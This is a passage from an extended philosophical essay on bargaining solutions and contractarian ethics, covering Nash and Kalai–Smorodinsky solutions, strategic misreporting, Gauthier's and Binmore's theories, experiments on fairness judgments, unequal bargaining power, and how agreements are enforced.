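Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth condition with monotonicity. Roughly, if one party's options improve and the other's best possible gain stays the same, the first party should not end up with less. Nash's solution can break this condition. Suppose the trust finds a better way to protect owls under B, which raises its gain from 7 to 8. The product for B rises to 112, and Nash's solution moves from C to B. The trust now gets 8 instead of 11 because one of its options improved. Under relative concession the parties stay with B, so the trust gets 8 instead of 7.

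Both conditions seem sensible, and I don't see how the firm and the trust could choose between them just by being more rational.

### An offer from outside

The outcome depends on the disagreement point as well as the rules. Suppose another landowner offers the firm work worth 8 if it walks away from the forest. The firm now rejects D, and its gains over having no agreement fall to 12 under A, 6 under B and 1 under C. The trust's gains stay the same, so the products are 24, 42 and 11. Although nothing in the forest has changed, Nash's solution moves from C to B, and the trust loses 4.

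A still has the highest sum, because the firm's offer reduces every sum by the same amount. Relative concession still leads to B. Levine and colleagues point out that wage negotiations work similarly, since workers can get a better deal when they could easily find other jobs. Whether such an advantage makes the outcome unfair is a separate question.

### Lotteries, payments and packages of rules

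A lottery is an odd way to choose a moral rule. People might draw lots for a parking space, but they would hardly do so to decide whether theft is allowed. Sometimes they can split what they are bargaining over instead. The firm and the trust could apply B in one part of the forest and C in another, which works as well as a lottery if their gains depend only on area. Splitting would not help them decide whether to build a single road.

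A payment can also even out the gains. Suppose the numbers in the table are thousands of dollars, and that both parties care equally about each additional dollar. They could adopt A and have the firm pay the trust 9. Each would then gain 11, and the product would be 121, higher than under any of the rules without a payment. Nash showed that under these conditions the parties should choose the bargain with the highest total gain and split that total equally. Adding up the gains is therefore a good way to choose a rule if the winners can compensate the losers. The trust may not regard $9,000 as a substitute for the trees, but in that case the numbers did not measure its gains in dollars.

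Parties who cannot use money may still be able to trade one rule for another. Suppose that under a ban on logging in the nesting season, the firm would lose 3 and the trust would gain 6, while if the trust's private road were opened to timber lorries, the firm would gain 6 and the trust would lose 2. If the rules were proposed separately, the firm would refuse the ban and the trust would refuse to open the road. If both rules are adopted together, the firm gains 3 and the trust gains 4.

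Nash worked through a barter example with the same structure. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so trading it separately would make no sense. Bill includes it because Jack is giving up a pen that Bill values at 10.

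This is a problem for Gaus's test for rules. If each rule must be better for everyone than having no rule on that matter, the parties discard both the nesting ban and the road rule before they can combine them. Gaus could let them treat the package as one rule, but then he would need to say which matters belong together. His test does protect people from having an obnoxious rule forced on them as part of a larger deal.

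Packages also make bargaining harder. Ten optional rules can form 1,024 codes, and the value of one rule may depend on which others are in force. Real parties will consider only a few of these combinations and may easily miss the best one.

### Misreporting what a rule is worth

Nash assumed that the parties know each other's preferences, but in practice the trust may have to ask the firm how much it values C. If the firm said 8 instead of 9, the product for C would appear to be 88, the parties would adopt B, and the firm would get 14 instead of 9.

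The trust can do the same under relative concession. If it claims that B is worth only 5 to it, its concession at B appears to be 58 percent, which is more than the firm's 55 percent at C. The parties adopt C, and the trust gets 11 instead of 7. Independence of scale prevents only the crudest exaggeration, in which a party multiplies all its utilities by the same number, a tactic that works if the parties add up utilities.

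The firm could also bluff about its outside offer. With the original gains, an imaginary offer worth 1 is enough to move Nash's solution from C to B. If both parties bluff too much, they may conclude that no agreement is possible and lose gains they could have had.

Some claims are easier to check than others. The trust can look up timber prices and ask to see the other landowner's offer, but the firm has no such way to find out how much the trust cares about owls. This gives the parties a reason to bargain over things they can observe, such as the number of acres closed to logging, and to be suspicious of precise utilities. A difference as small as 99 against 98 should therefore not decide the outcome.

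### Disagreement about the method

The parties may also disagree about how to choose. Adding up the gains leads to A, relative concession to B, and Nash's solution to C. The firm will want to add up the gains and the trust will prefer Nash's solution, since those methods serve them best. Each can give a respectable argument for its choice.

Bargaining over the method doesn't resolve their disagreement, because each method selects itself. Suppose they treat the three methods as options, each worth as much as the rule it chooses. The method that leads to A then has the highest sum, the one that leads to C has the highest product, and the one that leads to B has the smallest maximum concession. Artificial agents that have learned different fairness norms can run into a similar problem.

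According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, several theorists think that bargaining problems are inherently indeterminate and that any definite answer depends on unrealistic or controversial assumptions. One disputed assumption is symmetry, which Nash took to express equal bargaining skill. A firm with excellent negotiators might see no reason to bargain as if they were average. The encyclopedia's entry on contractarianism reports that John Thrasher argued in 2014 that contractarians are not entitled to assume symmetry, because they want to derive morality from rational choice alone. Johanna Thoma defended such assumptions in 2015.

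The methods still narrow the choice. None of them selects D, and they select A only if the parties are willing to compare their utilities directly. With lotteries, Nash's solution gives the firm about 11.4 and the trust 9.1, while relative concession gives them 13 and 7.8. The firm and the trust would probably be foolish to let the agreement collapse over the remaining difference.

### Gauthier's move away from bargaining

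By 1993 Gauthier had moved from minimax relative concession to Nash's solution. In 2013 he rejected the bargaining frame, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism explains. He now pictured the parties as rational cooperators who want to avoid wasting any benefit they could produce together, rather than as maximizers who each try to get as much as possible. They look for a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain more without someone else getting less.

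To choose among such outcomes, Gauthier proposed maximin proportionate gain. For the trust under B, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The cooperative minimum is what the trust gets if it receives none of the benefits of cooperation, which is 0.
2. The cooperative maximum is what it gets if it receives all the benefits it could, which is 12. The difference between these, 12, is its potential gain.
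3. Its actual gain under B is 7.
4. Its proportionate gain is 7/12, or 58 percent.

The firm's proportionate gain under B is 70 percent, so the smaller of the two gains is 58 percent. The smaller gain is 17 percent under A, 45 percent under C and 10 percent under D. The cooperators choose B because it makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible.

The arithmetic is the same as before, since a party that concedes 42 percent keeps 58 percent, but the reason for using it is different. Gauthier no longer has to show that hard bargainers would stop at B, which was difficult because they could defend so many other solutions. All four rules in the forest are Pareto-optimal, though, so wanting to avoid waste does not rule out any of them. The trust can agree to cooperate in Gauthier's sense and still ask why it should compare percentages when the product would give it C.

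### Binmore on codes that enforce themselves

The game theorist Ken Binmore first asks which codes could last. Without enforcement from outside the group, a code can last only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by breaking it while the others follow it.

Suppose the gains in the forest table are yearly, and that each year there is a one in five chance that the arrangement ends for some unrelated reason, so that it lasts five years on average. The firm could break any of the rules and take extra timber worth 15 before the trust noticed and ended their cooperation for good. Keeping D is worth only 10 to the firm over the five years, so the firm would break it. Suppose also that the trust could gain 12 by suddenly closing the forest to the firm. Keeping A is worth only 10 to the trust over the same period, so the trust would break it.

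B and C remain options because both parties do better by keeping either rule. The parties could also choose between B and C by lottery. A lottery between A and D would fail because the loser would break the chosen rule.

Self-interest does not determine which of the surviving codes the parties should follow. According to Binmore, fairness norms help people settle on the same equilibrium, much as drivers follow a convention about which side of the road to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the social contract describes his theory in terms of a "game of life", in which evolution sets the background conditions, and a "game of morals", in which people bargain. Binmore claims that the result is very much like Rawls's justice as fairness.

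Game theorists have also tried to derive Nash's solution from self-interested play. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim a share without seeing the other's claim. Both get what they claimed if the claims are compatible, and the disagreement payoff otherwise. As with Claudia and Laura's bottle of wine, every efficient division is an equilibrium. Nash then made the players slightly uncertain about which claims are compatible. A player who asks for 1 percent more now has to consider whether this reduces the chance of agreement by more than 1 percent. This trade-off balances for both players only near the division with the highest product. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein showed that a game of alternating offers can also lead to Nash's solution.

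Evolution might lead parties to divisions that fit Nash's solution without anyone calculating them. In *Nash, bargaining and evolution*, Bruner studied evolutionary models in which the parties are in unequal positions, and found a strong tendency towards such divisions. This helps to explain why they might become common, but it does not give the firm or the trust a moral reason to accept one.

### How people divide things and what they call fair

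Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, tested whether a fairness norm could survive when players had a reason to depart from it. They had 252 University of Michigan students play a version of the Nash demand game in groups of 12, changing partners and roles. The students claimed lottery tickets, each of which added one percentage point to their chance of winning $10. Claims close to the limit were only sometimes compatible. The game favoured the first role, so the main bargaining solutions gave different divisions.

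| Solution | First player's tickets | Second player's tickets |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal gains** | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| **Nash** | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| **Highest sum** | 9.9 | 2.1 |

The students first played ten practice games against computer opponents, whose claims gradually approached one of these divisions. This was enough to get the students to start near that division, whichever of the four it was, when they then played 40 games against one another.

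Groups that started near equal gains or near the highest sum did not stay there. In the main experiment, five groups started near equal gains, and by the end their typical claim in the first role was between 6.35 and 7.2 tickets. Nearly all the groups ended close to an exact equilibrium of the game, and by then a typical player could gain only about a third of a penny by changing her claim.

Levine and colleagues cite this experiment among the evidence that Nash's solution predicts how people divide resources. I think that overstates the result. Because players could claim only in steps of a tenth of a ticket, the game had 12 equilibria, which gave the first player from 6.3 to 9.3 tickets. That range included both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky divisions. Groups that started near equal gains all ended closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky than to Nash. Binmore and colleagues acknowledged that their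 design could not properly distinguish between the two solutions.

The experiment is better evidence for Binmore's view that a norm has to be an equilibrium to last, and that history helps determine which equilibrium people reach. The screen showed players which claim would have paid best against the others' previous claims, which may have encouraged them to maximize their payoffs. But players still moved away from equal gains when the experimenters removed that information in a further set of groups.

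Afterwards, the students said what they thought was a fair division. The typical answer in each group closely matched what its members had ended up claiming, although individual answers varied much more. About 35 percent said that people ought to "play fair" in such a situation, and the rest said it was acceptable to use one's bargaining power. If fairness norms adapt this quickly to what people already do, they can help a group keep to a code, but they don't provide much of an independent check on it.

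People who have nothing at stake also take bargaining power into account. In *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, Le Pargneux and Cushman ran five studies with 3,025 participants in the United States. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has more to lose if they do nothing, so Sam is in the stronger bargaining position.

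Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to do the unpleasant job. Across seven stories, the average was 60 when the stronger party asked and 42 when the weaker party did. For outright refusals to do the job, the averages were 53 and 32. When the stronger party's advantage came from having better alternatives, the gap was smaller, at 54 against 52 for requests and 40 against 33 for refusals.

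These ratings support the idea that bargaining power affects moral judgment, but they do not confirm Nash's formula. In one study, Le Pargneux and Cushman varied how much the weaker party had to lose. For example, one man stood to miss a bonus of $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000. The researchers expected participants to judge his refusal more harshly as the bonus grew, but its size made almost no difference. People seemed to notice who was in the stronger position and to pay little attention to by how much.

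Studies of how to divide a fixed amount fit bargaining theory more closely. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked outsiders for the morally best division between two unequally placed parties. When the parties had to negotiate with each other or with a third party, the outsiders overwhelmingly favoured the better-off one, and standard bargaining models predicted their answers precisely. When the money came as a donation, the outsiders preferred an equal split or one that helped the worse-off party. *Hard bargains and even splits*, a preprint covering 6,304 people in nine countries, reports the same reversal.

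People do not seem to apply the same formula in every situation. *Modeling fairness judgments of splits between multiple parties* notes that earlier experiments have found support for proportional splits, equal splits and splits that equalize net gains. If the firm and the trust asked outsiders for advice, their advice might depend on whether they saw the forest as something to negotiate over or as a gift to share.

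## Unequal bargaining power and those with nothing to offer

The bargaining formulas start from what each party would get without an agreement, regardless of how the parties came to be in that position. Suppose the owner of a workshop wants to hire a worker whose labour would bring in $100 a day. Without an agreement, he can rent out the workshop for $70 a day and she can make $2 a day collecting scrap, so working together gains them $28. If both care equally about each extra dollar, Nash's solution splits that gain in half, so she earns $16 and he keeps $84. If she instead had a vegetable plot that brought in $24 a day, the gain would shrink to $6 and her wage would rise to $27 for the same work.

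Rawls did not think that justice could depend on such things. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls says that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Rawls mentions political power, wealth and natural endowments alongside threat advantage. The objection runs as follows:

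1. Under a bargained code, each party's share depends on what it can withhold, what it can threaten, and how well it could manage alone.
2. These powers often come from inherited wealth, good health, luck or past violence.
3. Such things do not give anyone a moral claim to better terms.
4. A bargained code can therefore benefit everyone and waste nothing, and still be unjust.

Contract theorists normally rule out using force or fraud to reach an agreement, since someone who gives in to violence is no more secure than before. The workshop owner uses neither. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism notes that giving up rights under threat of violence is hard to distinguish from accepting bad terms under threat of poverty.

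Levine and colleagues discuss a similar worker, who accepts very low pay and very poor conditions because she has no better option. They acknowledge that nothing is wrong with this on a simple agreement-based view, although many people think it is wrong. They can treat the case as outside their theory's scope because the theory describes how people think. That exclusion would be harder to justify in a theory of what justice requires.

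Some people would reject the third premise. A roughly libertarian view holds that any arrangement is acceptable if the parties agree to it, and Levine and colleagues think many people see some merit in this view. They also note that people tend to prefer unequal shares when effort and ability differ, which bargaining theory would predict if those qualities were signs of bargaining power. They often are, but a skilled and hard-working person may still have little bargaining power because they have no good alternative to the deal.

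*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on their theory in June 2026, several about this problem. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked participants about two scenarios with "rational" outcomes of the kind Nash described. More than 80 percent judged the outcome immoral in one scenario, and "immoral" was also the most common answer in the other. Two scenarios can't show how people judge bargains in general, and Le Pargneux and Cushman's participants did think it more appropriate for the stronger party to ask for a favour. People may well accept the stronger party asking for more and still find some of the resulting deals immoral.

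*When consent isn't enough* (2026) suggests that outsiders who condemn a deal both parties accept may be doing their own cost-benefit analysis or putting moral norms first. If a worker accepts $16 a day to work with dangerous machines, one outsider might think that the worker has underestimated the danger, and another that nobody should work for that wage whatever the alternative. Only the second would still object after learning that the worker had judged the danger correctly.

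The owner may sincerely think the wage is fair. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, cite research showing that negotiators overestimate the fairness of their own positions. They add that when a procedure seems fair, people often accept outcomes they would otherwise reject. Letting the worker speak at a hearing might therefore make her more willing to take the $16, but it would not raise the wage. Mullen and Bauman argue that a full theory of moral thinking must also address whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just.

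### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier lets the parties know who they are and what they own, but he restricts how they may have obtained their advantages. Under his proviso, adapted from Locke, nobody may better their own position by worsening someone else's, though they may worsen another's position if they must do so to avoid worsening their own. To judge whether the owner has worsened the worker's position, Gauthier compares it with what it would have been if the owner had not been there.

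Suppose the worker did have the vegetable plot until the owner fenced it off to make her easier to hire. Under the proviso, they must bargain as if she still had it, so her wage is $27 instead of $16. But if a drought destroyed the plot, the owner did nothing to worsen her position, and the wage stays at $16. The proviso therefore still lets people profit from bad luck they didn't cause. According to the encyclopedia, differences in natural talent could also bring back domination, even if no one began with an advantage gained by wronging others.

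Real histories are also more complicated. The present owner may have bought the land from the grandson of the man who fenced it. This owner has not robbed anybody but still benefits from the robbery, and it is not obvious what income the worker's family would have today if it had never happened.

Gauthier defends the proviso by arguing that people will not willingly keep an agreement that rests on coercion. As a contractarian, he cannot justify it by saying that robbery is wrong. In *Morals by Agreement*, he imagines masters who spend a great deal forcing slaves to work. Both sides would seem to gain if the masters gave up their whips and the slaves served voluntarily. But once the whips are gone, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving.

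This is a good reason not to expect voluntary compliance with a coerced bargain, but a weaker reason for the masters to give up coercion, because they may foresee the noncompliance and keep using force. The proviso follows from the interests of both sides only if the strong need willing cooperation and gain more from it than they could take by force. Where force is easy to use and reliable, Gauthier needs some other reason for the strong to accept the proviso.

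### Moehler's guaranteed minimum

Under Moehler's rule for people who share no moral beliefs, each party first receives enough for basic needs, if there is enough for everyone, and bargaining power determines how the rest is divided. Unlike Gauthier's proviso, this minimum protects someone whose poverty nobody caused.

If the worker needs $25 a day to live, she must get at least that much, and the owner still does better than by renting out the workshop. If she needs $35, the owner would be left with at most $65, so he would rather take the $70 in rent. Someone else would have to pay the difference, and Moehler's rule would then have to cover a larger group.

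His case for the minimum appeals to self-interest. People who want lasting peace have reason to ensure that their opponents get enough to make cooperation worthwhile for them. A worker who cannot feed herself on her wage may steal from the workshop or burn it down, and even if she does neither, she cannot keep working for long.

But this argument depends on what the worker can do. Raising her wage from $16 to $25 costs the owner $9 a day. If a guard costs $5 a day and the owner can easily replace her when she falls ill, he may prefer to hire the guard. The argument is strongest when the poor are numerous or hard to replace, and weakest for someone too ill or isolated to disturb anyone. A guarantee that also covered this person would need a moral reason, such as the importance of her life.

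### General rules and changing roles

Parties can also reduce the effect of bargaining power by agreeing on general rules for many future situations. For example, two villages have one well each. Every summer, one well runs dry, and the water in the other is worth 10 to the villages together. If they bargain each summer, the village with water gets 9 and the other gets 1, whereas a rule of equal sharing would give each village 5.

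When the two wells fail equally often, each village averages 5 under either arrangement, but with the rule both avoid the bad years and the haggling. Each village can therefore accept the rule without caring about the other.

Now suppose the eastern well fails in nine summers out of ten. If the villages bargain each summer, the western one averages 8.2 and the eastern one 1.8. Equal sharing would give the western village 3.2 less a year, so it has little reason to agree. It might instead propose that whoever has the working well keeps most of the water, a general rule that names neither village but still favours the west.

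Levine and colleagues expect people to prefer renegotiation when it would serve them better than the standing rule. In their example, two coworkers both want a vacant office. A coworker who would lose under a seniority rule but has more leverage may want to settle the matter case by case.

General rules therefore help most where people change roles, as drivers and pedestrians or buyers and sellers do, and much less where the same people are always in the weaker position. The workshop owner knows he is unlikely to become a scrap collector. He might accept equal terms behind a veil of ignorance, but someone would first have to persuade him to set that knowledge aside.

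### Whether fairness can come from self-interest

Each of these remedies relies on a condition that the stronger party may not accept. The encyclopedia describes a dilemma for contractarians. If they put no constraints on the starting point, the result may simply reflect threat advantage. If they add moral constraints, it becomes unclear how much the agreement itself contributes.

Thrasher's objection to Nash's symmetry condition is one form of this problem. Thoma replied that contractarians can derive symmetry without moral assumptions, as long as they are clear about which question the imagined agreement is meant to answer.

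Even if Thoma is right, symmetry does not help the worker. Her $16 wage already satisfies it, because she and the owner each gain $14 over having no agreement. She objects that she started with $2 and he started with $70. An equal split of the gains preserves that difference, so a contractarian who defends symmetry still has to defend the starting point.

Several of the 2026 commentaries suggest adding moral content explicitly. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, criticize Levine and colleagues for conflating contractarianism and contractualism. They argue that explaining moral judgments about unequal parties requires principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. *Altruism and normative bargaining* (2026) proposes focusing more on bargaining under normative conditions than under actual ones, mainly to account for altruism. Gabriel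 and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, recommend a version of the theory centred on impartial deliberation, which they think could identify principles for aligning AI systems.

With these changes, an impartial panel could decide that the worker's lack of alternatives should not lower her wage. But the panel could not persuade an owner who cares only about profit by appealing to his interests, which is what contractarians hoped to do. *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), the reply by Levine and colleagues to their critics, credits the commentaries with clarifying the theory's limits and helping to extend it. This position is reasonable for a psychological theory, since people may use bargaining for some moral questions and impartial principles for others.

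### Those who cannot bargain

The worker at least has labour to sell. On the contractarian account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parties must be able to contribute to cooperation or at least threaten its stability. Many animals cannot deliberately do either, and they cannot discuss terms. Future people will be able to reason, but they cannot offer us anything now or punish us for what we leave them. Some severely disabled members of our communities cannot return the benefits they receive.

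Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that Levine and colleagues understate how many ordinary moral judgments their theory cannot easily explain, including judgments about animals and future generations. Contractualists face a related difficulty because their principles must be justifiable to each person. Suikkanen writes in *Contractualism* that critics have argued that Scanlon's view has implausible consequences for animals and for humans with limited cognitive abilities.

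The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that the contract excludes animals. Animal Ethics, an advocacy group, summarizes his argument this way: only rational parties can negotiate, and parties who know that they will be human have no self-interested reason to restrict themselves for the sake of animals. But a code can protect those who did not write it, as when parents and teachers write school rules that protect children too young to understand them. Carruthers's argument shows that self-interested authors would need a reason to extend protection to animals.

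Scanlon considers letting trustees object to principles on behalf of creatures that cannot speak for themselves. This works fairly well in his theory, because a trustee for pigs needs only a good objection to the way a farm treats them. In a contractarian bargain, the trustee also needs something to offer or withhold. Hutchins's conservationist acts rather like a trustee for wild species, and it can protect them only as far as its own bargaining power allows. A trustee for future people also has to guess what they will want.

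Contractors who care about the excluded might also negotiate protection for them. The encyclopedia describes an argument by the philosopher Andrew Cohen in which Bob agrees to a contract with Jane only if she recognizes the moral standing of his dog, Rosko. If Jane then harms Rosko, she violates a duty to the dog as well as to Bob. Agents may have altruistic objectives, so we need not assume, as many contractarians do, that the parties take no interest in one another's welfare.

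Julia Tanner objects that the protection then depends on what contractors happen to care about. Bob's contract doesn't protect a stray, and people may protect dogs but not rats or chickens. Asking for protection can also weaken Bob's bargaining position, because once Jane knows how much he loves Rosko, she can demand a concession. Susan Dimock raises a similar concern about people whose fellow feeling exposes them to exploitation, particularly women raised to put others first. Eva Kittay adds that a contract that leaves out dependent people will also tend to underestimate their carers' needs.

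Concern for descendants could give future people some protection. Generations also overlap, as Gauthier pointed out, so young people can bargain with older ones and later with their own children. This helps with pensions and school buildings, but it is less reliable for buried waste that will start to leak in 300 years, because every generation until then can benefit from ignoring it.

Lawrence Becker first questions how many disabled people are really unable to contribute. Many already do, and many others could with accommodation or rehabilitation, so society gains by providing it. For the rest, he proposes insurance that would offer a dignified standard of care to anyone who needs it. Suppose this care costs $50,000 a year and a healthy person has a one in a thousand chance of needing it. That person has a good reason to pay about $50 a year. Someone who already has the condition is certain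 to need the care, so a self-interested insurer would charge her the full $50,000. Charging everyone the same premium would solve this, but people who know they are healthy would then be paying for more than their own risk.

Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that disabled people who rely on others can help to build trust, a contribution that Becker's account may overlook, and that a society with more trust spends less on enforcing its agreements. Their argument plausibly describes many caring relationships, but it seems much less plausible for someone whose impairment prevents her from understanding what her carers are doing. Her claim to care should hardly depend on how much trust she inspires.

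A contractarian could instead limit the theory to what people who can reciprocate owe one another, and say that duties to animals or to the severely disabled have some other source. Levine and colleagues similarly think that parents' sense of duty to provide for their children probably comes from evolution rather than negotiation.

Limiting the contract's scope is honest, but it leaves open what happens when duties inside the contract conflict with duties outside it. A code that doesn't cover pigs may still protect property, and would then forbid a rescuer to take pigs from a cruel farmer. Such an agreement can leave the pigs worse off than before, because it restrains the people who would have helped them. The contract cannot settle when an outside duty overrides one of its rules, so someone has to decide that separately.

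### Contracts to dominate others

Carole Pateman and Charles Mills study people whom others kept out of the agreement even though they were perfectly able to bargain. In *The Sexual Contract*, Pateman argues that men have had an implicit contract to enforce patriarchy. Mills argues in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that white people have had a contract, sometimes explicit but often only implicit, to enforce white supremacy. The encyclopedia sorts the terms of these contracts into three kinds:

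- **Moral**: the dominant group values its members' lives more highly than those of the people it dominates.
- **Political**: it deprives the other group of effective political power.
- **Epistemological**: its members see themselves as intellectually superior.

Pateman and Mills use the idea of a contract to explain and condemn domination. They do not claim that the contracts they describe bind anyone, so Hume's objection that nobody inherits a promise does not apply. The slaveholders' code discussed earlier closely fits their description.

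Contractarians can answer, according to the encyclopedia, that excluding women and people of colour is irrational because they can obviously both benefit from cooperation and benefit others. Gauthier also thought that his theory could expose exploitation within families and other close relationships, by checking whether each person gains from an arrangement apart from any affection they feel. For example, a wife who does all the housework could ask what she would get from the marriage if she did not love her husband.

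The test is useful to someone who can leave or renegotiate. It is weaker as an argument against slavery, because slaveholders already benefited from other people's labour without offering fair terms. Free cooperation might have made the whole society richer while leaving the slaveholders poorer. If so, mutual advantage gave them no reason to free anyone unless somebody could force or compensate them.

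Stanford and Poulin, in *The difference between street parking and slavery*, object more generally that people experience moral norms as imposed from outside and do not feel free to change or ignore them. A town can renegotiate its parking rules, but hardly anyone thinks a new agreement could make slavery acceptable. The norm against slavery could still have come from agreement. Levine and colleagues suggest that people may have learned standards through agreement and then applied them to everyone, including people with no power to bargain. That might explain how belief in universal rights arose, but a slaveholder could accept the explanation and still ask why he should respect those rights.

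Pateman and Mills disagree about whether contract theory can help remedy injustice. In *Contract and Domination* (2007), Pateman extends her criticism to settlers' seizure of native peoples' lands and holds that contractarianism essentially permits domination. Mills thinks theorists can save the contract by starting from existing injustice and asking how to end it, including through reparations. Because he treats the parties to the contract as moral equals from the start, rather than relying on self-interest alone, he can condemn slavery even where the slaveholders would have kept profiting from it.

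## Why an agent would keep a code it has agreed to

Even people who bargain as equals may later gain by breaking the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two agents get 2 each if both keep a code and 1 each if neither does, but if only one breaks it, that agent gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Hobbes gave this temptation to a character he called the Foole, in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), "Of Other Laws of Nature" (Standard Ebooks edition). The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them is unjust, but he asks why he should not be unjust when it benefits him. His best case is a prize large enough to put him beyond other people's blame and power, such as a crown. Hobbes mentions a legal commentary in which Edward Coke wrote that an heir convicted of treason still inherits the throne, and that the conviction becomes void the moment he does.

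Hobbes replies that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. Someone who declares it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay in their society only if they make a mistake, and he cannot count on that. If he prospers anyway, he has been lucky, but his choice was still unreasonable.

This is a good answer to a Foole who announces his views. A quiet Foole, however, would agree to everything and cheat only when nobody was looking. Hobbes claims that such a person could not foresee other people's mistakes, but an embezzler who knows that nobody checks the accounts can foresee them quite well.

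There are three main ways to deal with the quiet Foole. An outside power can punish him, the people he cheats can refuse to cooperate with him again, or he can become disposed to keep agreements.

### Outside enforcement

Hobbes relied mainly on punishment to make people keep their agreements. He thought promises of mutual trust were not valid until some power could compel both sides to keep them, by threatening a penalty "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach of their covenant".

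Suppose the trader and the paperclip maker have agreed to leave each other's property alone. An agent gains 1 by raiding, whatever the other does. If a sovereign catches half of all raiders, a penalty above 2 makes raiding a losing choice. If he catches one in ten, the penalty must be above 10.

Enforcement does not require the agents to trust each other or care about justice, but it does use some of their resources. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, notes that enforcement imposes burdens that self-interested people would prefer to avoid, and that Hobbes weighed these against the harms of civil war. If policing reduces each agent's payoff from 2 to 1.6, each still does better than the 1 they would get by raiding each other.

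The sovereign also has to find out who broke the rules, and someone has to keep the sovereign from breaking them. Neither independent states nor Hutchins's agents have a sovereign above them.

### Repeated dealings

Agents who expect to meet again can punish each other by ending their cooperation. Suppose the trader and the paperclip maker play the same game in every round, and each leaves the other's property alone until one of them raids, after which both raid in every round. The discount factor δ is the weight an agent gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It is lower for impatient agents and for agents who may not meet again. An agent who cares equally about every round but thinks each round has a one in five chance of being the last has a discount factor of 0.8.

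1. An agent that keeps the agreement gets 2 in every round, which is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).
2. An agent that raids now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ).
3. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).
4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

The raider gains 1 once and then loses 1 in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.8 those losses are worth 4, so raiding leaves the raider worse off, but at 0.4 they are worth only about 0.67, which is less than the gain.

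The retaliation is credible because raiding is the best reply to an agent that will raid anyway. But permanent retaliation is a harsh response to what may have been a mistake. The agents can use a shorter punishment if they care more about the future. They also have to care more if raids take longer to discover.

| Response to a raid | Lowest discount factor that deters it |
|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation, starting in the next round | 0.50 |
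| Retaliation for three rounds, then peace | 0.54 |
| Retaliation for two rounds, then peace | 0.62 |
| Permanent retaliation, but only after three rounds of undetected raids | 0.79 |

A single round of retaliation does not deter a raider whose discount factor is below 1, because the raider gains 1 now and loses only 1 later. The last row of the table gives agents a reason to prefer simple rules, whose violations are usually easier to see.

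This kind of enforcement also fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both agents will raid in it. Since they will do so whatever happened earlier, they have no reason to hold back in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Agents who do not know when their dealings will end avoid this problem.

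### Bad codes can last too

The code that gives both agents a payoff of 2 is only one of many patterns of behaviour that repeated dealings can sustain. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient agents can sustain almost any pattern the game allows, as long as each agent does better on average than the worst payoff the others could force on it. In this game, the paperclip maker cannot force the trader below a payoff of 1, since the trader can always raid back.

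Suppose the two agents follow a code under which they leave each other alone for two rounds, and in every third round the paperclip maker raids the trader, who must not resist. Over three rounds, the trader gets 2, 2 and 0, an average of 1.33. The paperclip maker gets 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2.33. If either breaks the code, they go back to raiding each other forever. The trader is most tempted to break it just before a raid, but it does better to submit if its discount factor is about 0.83 or higher.

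This code is mutually beneficial but hardly fair. The threat that would protect a fair code also protects this one, and the trader cannot replace the unfair code alone. In a larger group, the members could also agree to punish anyone who helped the trader resist.

The folk theorem therefore explains how a code can survive, but it does little to predict which code a group will have and doesn't show that the code is just. This is why Binmore's theory also needs fairness norms.

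### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Neither punishment nor the loss of future cooperation gives the quiet Foole a reason to keep an agreement with a stranger he will never meet again. Gauthier tried to provide such a reason.

A straightforward maximizer, in his terms, always does whatever will benefit it most, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximizer is disposed to keep fair agreements with others who share that disposition, even when cheating would benefit it more. If it expects the other party to cheat, it cheats too.

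Both kinds of agent may have any objective. The egoist in Gauthier's 1983 lecture may be trying to maximize his own happiness or something else. Gauthier argues that the egoist overlooks how his way of choosing affects the opportunities he gets. He makes the most of each situation, but people who can see what he is like do not offer him the best opportunities.

The argument is simplest if everyone can read everyone else's disposition perfectly. Two constrained maximizers then cooperate and get 2 each. Constrained maximizers recognize a straightforward maximizer and refuse to cooperate with him, so he can't exploit them and always gets 1. In a population with some constrained maximizers, it is better to be one of them.

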